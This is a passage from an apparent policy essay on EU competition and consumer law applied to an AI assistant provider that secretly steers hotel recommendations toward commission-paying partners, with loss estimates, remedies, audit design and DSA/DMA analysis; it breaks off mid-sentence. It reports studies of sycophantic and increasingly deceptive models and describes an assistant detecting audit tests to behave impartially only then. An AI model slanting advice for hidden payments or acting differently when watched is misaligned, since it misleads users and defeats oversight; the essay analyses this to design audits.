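Under the requirement, Ana and Carla accept because they value the assistant more than their privacy, while Ben stays away. If providers compete, they offer the assistant for free and bid for data up to its full value. Ana and Ben then sell their data, but Carla keeps hers because nobody will pay the €20 she would need.

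The last column assumes that a single provider remains and can charge users half of what the assistant is worth to them. That provider pays Ana only €10 for her data, just enough to make up for her lost privacy, and she ends up with less than she had under the requirement. Economides and Lianos therefore argue that abolishing the requirement is not enough unless something creates or imitates competition for the data.

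The middle column is optimistic because it assumes that serving another user costs nothing, when assistants are expensive to run. If competing providers charged each user €4 to cover that cost, every figure in the column would fall by €4, but all three users would still do better than under the requirement.

The same reasoning shows how dominance could matter for advice. Suppose Provider A told everyone about its commissions, and each diverted booking earned it €12 but cost the user €15 extra. The commission would be too small to compensate informed users for the slant, so under competition an honest assistant should attract them. But a user who books one night a year, values the assistant at €30 and has no good alternative will keep using it despite the slant. Dominance can explain why people put up with slanted advice when they know about the slant, but it explains much less when they don't.

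### What Provider A's users lose

Suppose users make 10 million one-night bookings a year by following Provider A's answers. The audit found that the commercial arrangement raised recommendations of partner hotels by 12 percentage points. If users are equally likely to follow any recommendation, the arrangement diverts 12% of these bookings. Suppose also that a diverted booking costs €15 more on average for a room of equal quality. The €25 gap between the Miramar and the Alba was for a single pair of hotels, not an average.

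10,000,000 × 0.12 × €15 = €18 million a year

The loss averages €1.80 per booking, but it falls entirely on the 1.2 million bookings that the arrangement diverted. The money goes to the partner hotels and Provider A.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that the rooms are of equal quality. If guests would value the partner rooms at €10 more than the alternatives, the loss falls to €5 a booking, or €6 million in total. If they would value them at €20 more, they gain €6 million in total. Guest ratings and room descriptions are unlikely to establish a difference in value of €5 or €10, so Provider A's economists would focus on this assumption.

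The calculation also holds hotel prices fixed. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) illustrates why that is risky. It reports 30 simulations of a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. When the companies could not change their terms, an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on saved its user $13.70 per rental day. When they could, they responded mainly by raising their daily rates, and the saving fell to $8.70.

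Under a simpler forecast that the researchers had fixed in advance, renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more. In the simulations, these renters paid about $0.40 more, which was indistinguishable from zero. Simulated renters are poor evidence about real ones, but the gap shows how hard it is to predict who pays when sellers adjust.

Hotels would also adjust their prices. If partner hotels raised their rates by €5 to cover the commission, users would pay another €12 million on the 2.4 million bookings those hotels would have won anyway. If hotels outside the scheme cut their rates by €2 to win back guests, users would save €12.8 million on those hotels' 6.4 million bookings, which would offset most of the €18 million loss. An authority should therefore present the €18 million as one estimate in a wide range.

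### Entry, mistakes and differences between users

The usual argument that high profits attract better competitors is weak when customers cannot see who offers a better deal. The profit from secret commissions also attracts entrants, but an entrant can most easily share in that profit by taking commissions itself.

Maier and colleagues predict that a more helpful kind of entrant, the comparison service, will appear and hold the mark-up on sponsored options down to the cost of a comparison, a fraction of a cent. This is plausible for hotel rooms, because their prices are public. But users would still have to think of comparing, and Maier and colleagues accept that comparison services would not help people who lose money the moment they follow a recommendation, such as someone in financial distress who takes out a bad loan.

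An authority could also mistakenly condemn personalisation that helps people, such as recommendations that draw on a live data feed from partner hotels. Suppose stopping a harmful policy saves users €18 million a year, while stopping a helpful one costs them €6 million. The authority should then act if it thinks the chance of harm is above 25%. If a mistaken decision also deterred other providers from useful personalisation, raising the total cost to €54 million, the threshold would rise to 75%. A test that separates the commissions from the data feed is worth the extra work because it makes a mistake less likely.

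Experts can misjudge the effects of biased advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some of them first discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart. But the advice was still informative despite its bias. The users' choices moved closer together, and their answers became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer.

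That experiment compared biased advice with no advice, but an authority would compare Provider A's advice with the advice the same assistant could give without the bias. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people's choices converged less. An assistant can therefore be useful and still leave its users worse off than an honest version would.

Another worry is that an authority that condemns bad advice will end up deciding what good advice is. The Autorité de la concurrence considers the quality of answers an important part of competition between assistants, but it describes a good answer as one that is relevant and suits the request and its context, which is too general to rank two hotels. In the hotel scheme, an authority can avoid making its own ranking by comparing Provider A's answers with those the same assistant gives when nobody is paying. Flattery is harder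 to assess because it cannot be switched off to allow a similar comparison, and nobody can say exactly how agreeable an assistant should be.

People also want different things from an assistant. A business traveller whose employer pays may want a quick answer and not mind a room that costs €15 more. Carla and Ana feel differently about privacy. Provider A could argue that its terms suit most people and that an authority would impose a minority's tastes on everyone. In the model of Economides and Lianos, however, these differences are a reason to let people choose, and the requirement does harm because it offers everyone the same bargain. Provider A's argument is also weak for overpriced rooms, since hardly anyone paying their own bill prefers to pay €15 more for the same quality.

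The objection that smaller firms do the same is harder to answer. If bookings are proportional to users, the rival with 10% would cost its own users €3 million a year by running an identical scheme, and each diverted booking would cost the same €15. Provider A's size makes it a better use of the authority's time, but does not show that dominance caused the harm. The courts in the Facebook case disagreed about how closely the two must be linked. The economic argument for a link is convincing if users know about the slant and feel unable to leave. If they don't know, the authority would need other evidence, such as that hotels pay for favourable treatment only because Provider A controls so many recommendations.

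### How competition can breed manipulation

Provider A's users might not get better advice in a competitive market, although an exploitation case assumes they would. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why firms may hide charges from customers even when competition is intense and advertising is free.

Their main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing to provide and nobody thinks about when booking. Competition forces Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room for $80 and recovers the other $20 from the extras.

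A rival called Transparent then offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns people about Hilton's charges. But a guest who understands the warning can book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of paying for parking. If the inconvenience is equivalent to paying $10, the stay effectively costs $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100. Transparent therefore teaches Hilton's customers to avoid the charges but doesn't win their business, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

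Hidden charges can survive if the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras. In the Hilton example, avoiding $20 of extras costs a guest $10, so the threshold is 50%. Suppose 80% of guests are unaware. Hilton then earns an average of $16 per guest from extras, so competition brings the room price to $84. Unaware guests pay $104 in total, while aware guests pay $84 and bear $10 of inconvenience. Hilton makes no excess profit, and the unaware guests subsidise the aware ones.

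The same thing could happen with assistants. Suppose an honest rival takes no commissions and has to charge €4 a year to cover its costs. A user who learns about Provider A's scheme could switch, or could keep the free assistant and check hotel prices elsewhere. If they book two nights a year and each check takes €1 worth of their time, staying is cheaper. Competition would then do little to make assistants honest, and an authority could not plausibly claim that competition would have given users better advice.

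The curse depends on how the honest rival makes money. If it earned enough from labelled advertising or from subscriptions for extra features, it could offer its basic assistant free too, and an informed user would have good reason to switch. In the hotel example, competition turns the income from hidden charges into cheaper rooms, whereas a dominant provider could keep much of such income as profit.

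Customers learn in some markets. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer extra bank fees the longer they have had an account. But they also point out that new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new hidden charges. Learning would probably be slower with assistants, because bank fees appear on a statement, while a hotel guest isn't told about the €15 they could have saved.

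Language models may learn to deceive under competitive pressure even if nobody asks them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Another language model, playing 20 customers, chose between them, and the researchers trained the first model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They repeated this with election statements and social media posts about the news, then checked the results for deception.

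| Share of messages with the problem | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches misrepresenting the product, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches misrepresenting the product, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election statements with disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Election statements with disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
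| Social media posts with disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts with disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Deception mostly increased, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful. The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's social media posts, started from a low base, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Success and deception did not always rise together. In one version, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, although it won hardly any more customers. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

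These models were competing as sellers, and hotels that write text for assistants face similar pressure. In an experiment by Chu and Hou, brands that did not tailor their descriptions to language models received no recommendations once their competitors did. Each brand therefore had to tailor its descriptions too, including with invented evidence. A provider that trained its assistant on bookings or user ratings could put the same kind of pressure on the assistant itself. The results give reason to doubt that competition will keep assistants honest, though they do not show that competition between providers has created this pressure.

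### Whether honesty pays

Providers can also compete on trust. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, which makes commercial sense only if some users value it. Claude's growth in 2026 is weak evidence that they do, because the boycott of OpenAI and the quality of Anthropic's models also helped. Users can see whether an assistant shows advertisements, but they could not check a promise to take no secret commissions. That makes such a promise less valuable to an honest provider and easier for a dishonest one to copy.

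There is better evidence on flattery, because users can see it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that commercial incentives may make flattery permanent, but also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI corrected itself in that case, but the later protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest that users don't consistently reject an agreeable assistant.

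Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that companies are competing to flatter users more. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. In their experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. These findings are compatible with the warning about training, since companies may already have reached the amount of flattery that users like best. But they suggest that competition limits flattery at some point.

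Extending that finding to commissions would be risky. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect flattery and discount it, and the convergence was stronger among those who used AI at least weekly. People can learn from experience that an assistant always agrees with them, but they are much less likely to learn which hotels pay it commissions.

### Whether today's market passes the usual screen

Many scholars who accept exploitation cases in principle would reserve them for markets that meet four conditions. Barriers to entry must be high and lasting. The firm must have "enhanced" dominance, which usually means it owes its position to special legal rights or to past exclusion of rivals, not just to a good product. There must be no sector regulator better placed to act. Consumers must suffer harm beyond the unfair price or term itself. Scholars developed these conditions for excessive prices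 and have since applied them to digital platforms. Authorities can use them to choose cases, but they are not a test of whether conduct is lawful.

The assistant market only partly meets the condition on entry barriers. Launching an assistant is fairly easy, but reaching enough users is hard. The Autorité de la concurrence adds that companies with search technology can find relevant documents more easily, that established providers have agreements with news publishers, and that the cost of complying with regulation may favour incumbents. The barriers to expansion are therefore substantial, but market shares changed so much in 2026 that it is too early to call them lasting.

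No provider clearly has enhanced dominance. OpenAI won its lead mainly with a product people liked, and its share is below the level at which EU law presumes dominance. Google's record of excluding rivals would count against it mainly in a case about the generated answers on its search page. Some scholars would also call dominance enhanced if a platform sets the rules for businesses that depend on it. A large assistant might qualify, since it decides which hotels users see. But nearly every platform sets such rules, so this version of the condition would exclude few cases.

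Assistants have no sector regulator, but several EU laws may apply to them. The Autorité de la concurrence recommends fully enforcing existing rules before adopting new ones, and names the AI Act, the DMA, the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the Data Act. Before treating this condition as met, an authority would have to examine whether any of these laws could stop the hotel scheme.

The condition of additional harm is the hardest to meet in Provider A's case. Facebook's data collection also made it harder for rivals to compete, but the hotel scheme has no comparable effect on rival assistants. The most likely additional harm is to competition between hotels. If a hotel gains more bookings by raising its commission than by lowering its price, hotels will compete more on commission than on value for guests, and even people who never use the assistant could pay more for rooms. That effect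 is probably small while assistants send hotels so few visitors, but it would grow as they send more.

On these criteria, no current provider is a strong candidate for an exploitation case over steering. Provider A would come closer if its 60% share had lasted for years, but it could still fail the conditions on enhanced dominance and additional harm.

The screen suits visible terms better than secret ones. It gives weight to entry barriers because new competitors normally protect customers, but they offer little protection against terms customers cannot see. The screen also tends to rule out cases in which a dominant firm harms only its own users, because scholars usually look for the additional harm in effects on competition. An authority that followed it strictly might not act against Provider A even if booking records confirmed the whole €18 million.

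## Remedies and how compliance could be checked

If an authority takes the case anyway and wins, it has to tell Provider A what to change and find a way to check whether Provider A has complied. Checking may be the harder task, because users could not see the hotel scheme.

### What an authority can order

The European Commission can prohibit an abuse and fine the company up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous year. It can also order the company to take steps, such as redesigning a product, if they are proportionate and necessary to end the infringement. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, as it did over WhatsApp. Alternatively, it can turn changes the company offers into binding commitments and close the case without finding an abuse or imposing a fine. A company that breaks its commitments can be fined up to the same 10% cap, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust*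 (2013).

Commitments would suit an authority that doubts that a court would treat a slanted answer as a trading condition, because the authority would not have to prove that it is one. But the next authority to bring such a case would have no finding to rely on.

A large enough fine could make the hotel scheme unprofitable. Suppose Provider A earns €12 from each of the 1.2 million bookings it diverts each year. That comes to €14.4 million a year, or €72 million over five years. If Provider A thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, only a fine above €360 million would deter it.

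Even a fine of that size would not settle how Provider A should rank hotels. It could rank them by price, by guest ratings, or by how closely they match the request, and each method would produce different answers. No single method is the impartial one, but the authority does not have to choose. It can order that the assistant give the same answers it would give without information about which hotels pay commissions. Provider A could still collect commissions and decide what makes a good hotel, and an auditor would have a definite standard to test against.

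### How Meta carried out the German order

The Facebook case shows how long it can take to carry out an order like this. The Bundeskartellamt imposed no fine in 2019, which JD Supra describes as typical for an entirely new theory of harm. It gave Facebook four months to propose solutions and 12 months to stop combining data without consent, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Bundeskartellamt hits „don't like“-button on Facebook*. The case took more than five years to close, while Facebook and the Bundeskartellamt litigated and negotiated over what Facebook had to change.

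Meta's first solution was an "accounts center", where users could choose whether to link their accounts on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Linking them let Meta use the combined data for advertising. The Bundeskartellamt considered this version "seriously deficient" because it did not inform users neutrally and made some relevant information hard to find.

Meta presented a revised version in February 2023. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Meta (Facebook) introduces new accounts center* (2023), Meta had changed wording and design elements that could have nudged people to link their accounts, replaced "information" with "personal data", and made it much simpler to separate accounts. People could use each service separately with all its main functions, or link their accounts and get extras such as posting to several services at once. The authority thought this allowed a "largely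 free and informed" decision, but warned against simply applying that assessment to other kinds of choice.

The accounts center covered only Meta's own services. For data from other companies' websites and apps, Meta added a separate "cookie" setting. People who refused to let Meta combine these data could make an exception for Facebook Login, which lets them sign in to other sites with their Facebook account. Previously, they had to accept all the tracking to use Facebook Login. Meta also sent users who had agreed in the past a notification with a link to the new options. It still combines some data for security whatever users choose, though only for a limited time.

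According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), these measures did not remove every concern. The authority used its discretion to close the case because it considered the package good enough and because other authorities now had suitable powers.

The announcement gives no figures on how many people separated their accounts. The authority judged the quality of the screens. That is a reasonable test if the aim is a free choice, but it does not show how much data Meta stopped combining.

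The DMA, which now requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining data across services, provides a little more evidence. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) mentions that a "significant percentage" of users refused at Microsoft and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but gives no number. The Commission planned to collect evidence on uptake at Meta after the company introduced a revised advertising choice in January 2026. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), the company's finance chief said she expected the new choice screens to affect revenue more in the second quarter than in the first. That suggests some people are choosing less tracking, but she didn't say what share. An authority that orders Provider A to offer its users a choice should also require the company to report how many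 people see it and what they choose.

### Microsoft's browser ballot

In December 2009, Microsoft settled a case about tying Internet Explorer to Windows. It promised to show European users a screen offering a choice of browsers until 2014. The screen appeared in March 2010 for people who had Internet Explorer as their default, and by November they had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. The European Commission called the screen very successful, although a download does not show that anyone kept using the browser.

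Then Microsoft released an update, Windows 7 Service Pack 1, without the browser choice screen. From May 2011 to July 2012, about 15 million users did not see it. Microsoft blamed a "technical error", according to Out-Law News' *Microsoft fined €561m over breach of commitments on website browser choice*. In late 2011, Microsoft told the Commission that it was complying. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* says the Commission learned of the lapse only when rivals reported it. The Commission had not appointed a trustee to monitor Microsoft, an omission that the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, later called "naive". In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking commitments.

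A missing screen is very easy to detect, since anyone with the new version of Windows could have noticed it. But if an update to Provider A's assistant brought back a preference for partner hotels, neither users nor rivals would see anything unusual. The authority therefore could not rely on complaints or on the company's own reports.

### Labelling paid influence

A labelling order would require the assistant to disclose beside a hotel's name that the hotel pays Provider A and that the payment may have affected the recommendation. The label would cost very little to build. The main cost would be lost commissions if users reacted to it, but the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that most would not.

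Provider A could also weaken the label without breaking the order. It could print "may include partners" under every answer, even those that no payment had influenced, until people stopped reading it. It could also label the Miramar correctly but describe it more warmly than the Alba.

A label would be more useful if it gave users the facts they were missing, for instance that the Alba costs €25 less and pays no commission. The authority could go further and make the assistant show a short comparison table before recommending anything. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, sponsored recommendations almost disappeared when users asked for a table first. Making the table the default would protect people who don't think to ask for one. But it would make answers longer for everyone, and Provider A would still choose which hotels to include.

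### Keeping commercial data away from the answers

The authority could instead require the company to ensure that the system that chooses and describes hotels never learns which ones pay. A separate system would calculate the commission after the user had booked. This would remove the cause of the slant without depending on users to notice anything.

Provider A would lose the money hotels now pay for better placement, and it would have to rebuild part of its product. The assistant should still receive live prices and room availability, but Provider A would have to accept the same data from hotels outside the partner scheme. If only partners could send live availability, the assistant could infer which hotels were paying.

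Other traces of the payments are harder to remove. A model trained on past bookings may have learned to favour partner hotels by name. Engineers who know which hotels pay could choose a ranking rule that favours those hotels, such as extra weight for loyalty programmes, without mentioning commissions.

Meta has to maintain a similar separation under the DMA, which restricts how large platforms use non-public data from their business customers. Meta (2026) describes this as building systems that "demonstrate a negative", namely that it does not use the data in prohibited ways. Access records can show which programs opened a database but not what a model learned from it earlier, so an authority that ordered separation would still have to test the assistant's answers.

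### An unsponsored mode

Provider A could offer a setting in which payments have no effect on answers. A mode that ignores the user's history would not ensure this, because the assistant could still favour the Miramar using only the request.

Meta's "less personalised ads" option gives some idea of what such a mode might cost a provider. Meta said in 2025 that the option used about 12% of the personal data that fully personalised ads used. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop* reports that conversions (the purchases, sign-ups and other actions advertisers want from an ad) fell by 70% on Meta's own services and by 60% elsewhere. Meta was arguing against the Commission's demands at the time and had good reason to stress the cost. Hotel commissions may also respond quite differently from advertising.

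The option also shows how a company can offer a choice that few people will take. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, examines the screens Meta introduced in January 2026. Users first choose between paying to avoid ads and accepting them, and only those who accept ads learn about the less personalised version. That version has ad breaks that interrupt browsing, and Meta warns that its ads will be "less related to your interests". BEUC thinks most users will find the personalised version already selected, because Meta carried over settings from an earlier design in which it told users they were "all set" before they reached the second choice.

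Meta maintains that the choice is neutral and that the less personalised option goes well beyond what the law requires. BEUC has campaigned against Meta's model since 2023, so it is not impartial either. But its point about ad breaks is persuasive, because having less data about users does not force a company to interrupt them with ads.

Provider A could likewise put the unsponsored mode three menus deep, run it on an older model, and describe it as giving "less relevant suggestions". The default would matter most. Suppose 10% of users switch away from the default, whichever mode it is, and these users book as often as everyone else. The estimated loss to users would then fall from €18 million a year to €16.2 million if the sponsored mode is the default, or to €1.8 million if the unsponsored mode is.

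Giving users a choice about slanted advice is also questionable, since hardly anyone wants to overpay for a hotel room. An unsponsored mode makes sense if users of the sponsored mode get something in return, such as a free service that would otherwise cost money. If they get nothing, the authority should end the slant for everyone.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They call for assistants that users control, rather than the provider, and that act only for those users, running on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. A provider that earned nothing from a recommendation would have no reason to slant it. But somebody would have to pay for the computing that commissions now help to fund, and hotels could still write misleading descriptions to influence the assistant. An authority also could not create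 such assistants by ruling against Provider A. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want public access to computing power and models, open standards, and new market regulation.

### Logs and outside audits

The authority needs records, whatever else it orders. For each hotel request, Provider A could store the version of the model and its instructions, the hotels the assistant considered, the data it received about them, and the final answer. An independent auditor could then rerun a random sample of requests with the payment information removed.

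Storing the records would be cheap, but it could considerably reduce users' privacy, because conversations with an assistant are often personal. Provider A should keep only the parts of a conversation that affected the recommendation, remove names, and delete the records after, say, a year. With less detail, an auditor might miss steering that relied on something a user had said earlier.

Even a complete log of final answers would not show an auditor that the assistant considered the Alba and dropped it. An auditor can also examine the wrong thing. The DMA requires the largest platforms to submit independently audited descriptions of how they profile consumers. An auditor could confirm that Provider A had described its ranking system accurately without measuring how often the system favours partners. The authority should therefore choose or approve the auditor, who should work from raw records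 rather than Provider A's summary.

### A quarterly test for Provider A

Suppose the authority lets Provider A keep its commissions but orders it to stop them from influencing answers. Every quarter, an auditor repeats the original audit, comparing the assistant as users get it with a version that has no information about partnerships. Provider A passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is below 2 percentage points.

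This puts the burden on Provider A. A small, imprecise audit fails because its interval is too wide, whereas it would be the easiest to pass if the rule only required that the audit find no significant effect. With 1,000 requests in each group, as in the first audit, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so Provider A would fail even if the two groups had identical results.

The number of requests depends on how often an honest provider should pass. If partners appear in 24% of answers in both versions, each group needs about

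n = (1.96 + z)² × 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 0.02²

requests. Here z is 0 for a 50% chance of passing, 0.84 for 80% and 1.645 for 95%. The last row of the table changes the assumption and supposes that a one-point effect remains.

| True partner effect | Chance of passing | Requests per quarter, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | about 7,000 |
| None | 80% | about 14,300 |
| None | 95% | about 23,700 |
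| 1 point | 95% | about 96,000 |

About 24,000 requests a quarter seems a sensible target. That is more than 40 times as many as in the French test of May 2026, but software can send them and sort most of the answers. People would still have to check a sample.

The auditor could use fewer requests by putting each one to both versions. If the two answers differed on whether to recommend a partner in only 10% of cases, about 3,250 requests, or 6,500 answers, would give the same 95% chance. In either design, as in the first audit, the requests must be genuinely different from one another.

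An honest provider with a 95% chance of passing each quarter has about a 19% chance of failing at least once in a year. A first failure should therefore lead to a larger repeat test, with penalties only if that test confirms the result. A provider with a true effect of exactly 2 points would pass about one test in 40.

The 2-point limit is a compromise. On the earlier assumptions, a 2-point effect would still cost users €3 million a year, compared with €18 million under the original scheme. A 1-point limit would halve the €3 million but require about four times as many requests.

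### How Provider A could pass and still favour its partners

The test measures an average, which can hide a strong effect on a few people. If the assistant favoured partners by 15 points in a tenth of requests, perhaps those sent late at night, and not at all in the rest, the average would be only 1.5 points. A large enough audit would often pass the assistant. Checking ten groups of users to the same standard would take ten times as many requests, so the auditor should concentrate on the groups Provider A has most reason to exploit.

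Counting recommendations also misses changes in tone, so the auditor should compare the descriptions of partner and non-partner hotels as well.

One problem with model updates is timing. Provider A could pass a compliance test on Monday and release a new model on Tuesday that nobody would test for three months. Microsoft's browser ballot disappeared in a similar way, with a Windows update. The authority could require a new test before any major change to the model, its instructions or the ranking system, and run surprise tests in between.

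Updates can also make the comparison misleading. Suppose Provider A trains a new model on bookings from the years when the assistant favoured partners. The model might then recommend partners in 35% of answers in the version users get and in 34% with the partnership information removed. The gap is only one point, but both figures are far above the 24% partners got in the original comparison. To catch this, the auditor could keep an older version as a reference and follow individual hotels as they join or leave the scheme. A hotel that joins should not start to appear more often than similar hotels that stay out.

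Provider A might also recognise the test. Thousands of tidy requests from new accounts do not look like ordinary use, and the company could make the assistant behave impartially whenever it detected them. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A model might also learn to treat artificial requests differently even if no engineer designed it to. The auditor can make the tests harder to spot by using the ordinary app, older accounts and wording from real requests, but can never be sure that this has worked.

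A better safeguard is to test on real users. Provider A could permanently give a random 1% of them answers from the version without partnership information. If users make 20 million hotel requests a year, this would produce about 50,000 answers a quarter, far more than the test needs. Because every request would be genuine, the assistant could not behave differently during tests. The authority could also compare what the two groups actually booked and paid, which artificial prompts cannot show. Provider A would still be running the experiment, so the auditor should assign users to the groups and check that the 1% receive the right version.

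## When another law would serve better

Quarterly tests could begin only after an authority had won its case, and Provider A's users would keep losing an estimated €18 million a year until then. A different law that ended the hotel scheme sooner would serve them just as well. Several laws might apply, and the EU's main consumer law describes the scheme more precisely than Article 102 does.

### Hidden payments under consumer law

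The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers any business that deals with consumers, whatever its size. It prohibits practices that mislead or pressure people into decisions they would not otherwise make. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that they influenced anyone. One of these, added in 2019, is answering a consumer's search query "without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment specifically for achieving higher ranking".

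Provider A appears to do this. Under the 2019 amendment, the payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per transaction in return for a better position. The authority would need evidence that the payments affect which hotels the assistant recommends, and that users aren't told. It would not have to define a market or prove that anyone overpaid.

Provider A could reply that its assistant gives advice, not search results. That defence is weak when somebody has asked for a hotel in central Lisbon for at most €150, because the directive defines ranking as relative prominence, however a company presents it. A better defence is that hotels pay for bookings and not "specifically" for a higher position, since the amendment excludes general charges such as listing fees unless their purpose is to buy a better position. The audit would help the authority answer this defence, because it shows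 that the arrangement raises recommendations of partner hotels by 12 percentage points. The authority would still want to separate the effect of the commissions from that of the live data feed, as it would in a competition case.

If the annex did not apply, the authority could argue that calling the Miramar "the best match for you" without mentioning the commission is misleading. It would then have to show that the missing information was likely to change the average consumer's decision. Provider A could cite the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which warnings and labels did not significantly change what people chose.

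The annex rule prohibits only hidden payment, so a label would be enough to comply with it. An authority could argue that even a disclosed slant is unfair under the directive's general requirement of professional diligence, but that argument would be much less certain to succeed.

National authorities enforce the directive, and their budgets and willingness to act vary. When a practice affects several countries, their authorities can act together, and the maximum fine must then be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. Consumers can also claim compensation, and consumer organisations can sue on their behalf.

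The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so an authority that waited for the law would probably wait years.

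### The Digital Services Act and the limits of "search engine"

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, has three rules that look useful. Companies must not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, must label advertisements, and must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. But the text published by the Council of the European Union applies all three to "online platforms", which are services that store what users post and spread it to the public, such as social networks. An assistant that answers one person in private does not obviously fit that definition.

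On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. The three platform rules therefore still do not apply to it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, had argued for treating it as both a search engine and a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label has a drawback, because platforms enjoy "safe harbour", a protection from liability for what their users upload. A chatbot's answers are not uploaded by its users.

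The designation may also leave out much of what people do with the assistant. In Stan's example, a request for the names of local election candidates should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. By the same reasoning, the DSA would cover an assistant that searches the web for hotels in Lisbon, but perhaps not one that suggests a hotel without searching. OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", though, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may be a system related to its search service.

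The additional duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If the Commission also designated Provider A, the company would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to consumer protection, and pay for an independent audit every year. It would also have to give approved researchers access to data and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, though this last duty would not stop the hotel scheme, which works without profiling.

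Very large search engines must also publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. The archive might not cover hotel commissions, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something shown in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information", and Provider A would again say that hotels pay for bookings rather than promotion.

The DSA is therefore better at exposing steering than at prohibiting it. Its ban on manipulative design would add little even if it applied to assistants, because the ban excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed the first in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, when it fined the social network X €120 million for faults that included a deceptive verification badge and an inadequate advertising archive.

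### Could an assistant be a gatekeeper?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closer to the aims of a competition case. It imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that provide certain listed services, and the Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm. A company normally qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and if its service has had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The Commission can also designate smaller companies after a market investigation.

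The Digital Markets Act's list of core platform services includes "virtual assistants". Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* quotes the definition, which covers software that processes questions or tasks and, in response, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The drafters had Siri and Alexa in mind, but an assistant that recommends a hotel and passes the booking on to it also seems to provide access to another service. Some commentators think that ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the definition because they mainly produce answers themselves, though that view is harder to defend now that assistants book taxis.

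So far the question is theoretical. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, none of them a virtual assistant. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper. The Commission decided not to propose changes to the DMA, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that assistants might instead be designated as search engines, which the DMA also lists, since the Commission now treats ChatGPT as one under the DSA.

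Provider A might have too few business users to meet the DMA's threshold. For virtual assistants, the DMA counts developers who make their apps or functions available through the assistant. Hotels that only pay commission might not count, even if there were 10,000 of them.

If the Commission did designate Provider A, three of the DMA's rules would matter:

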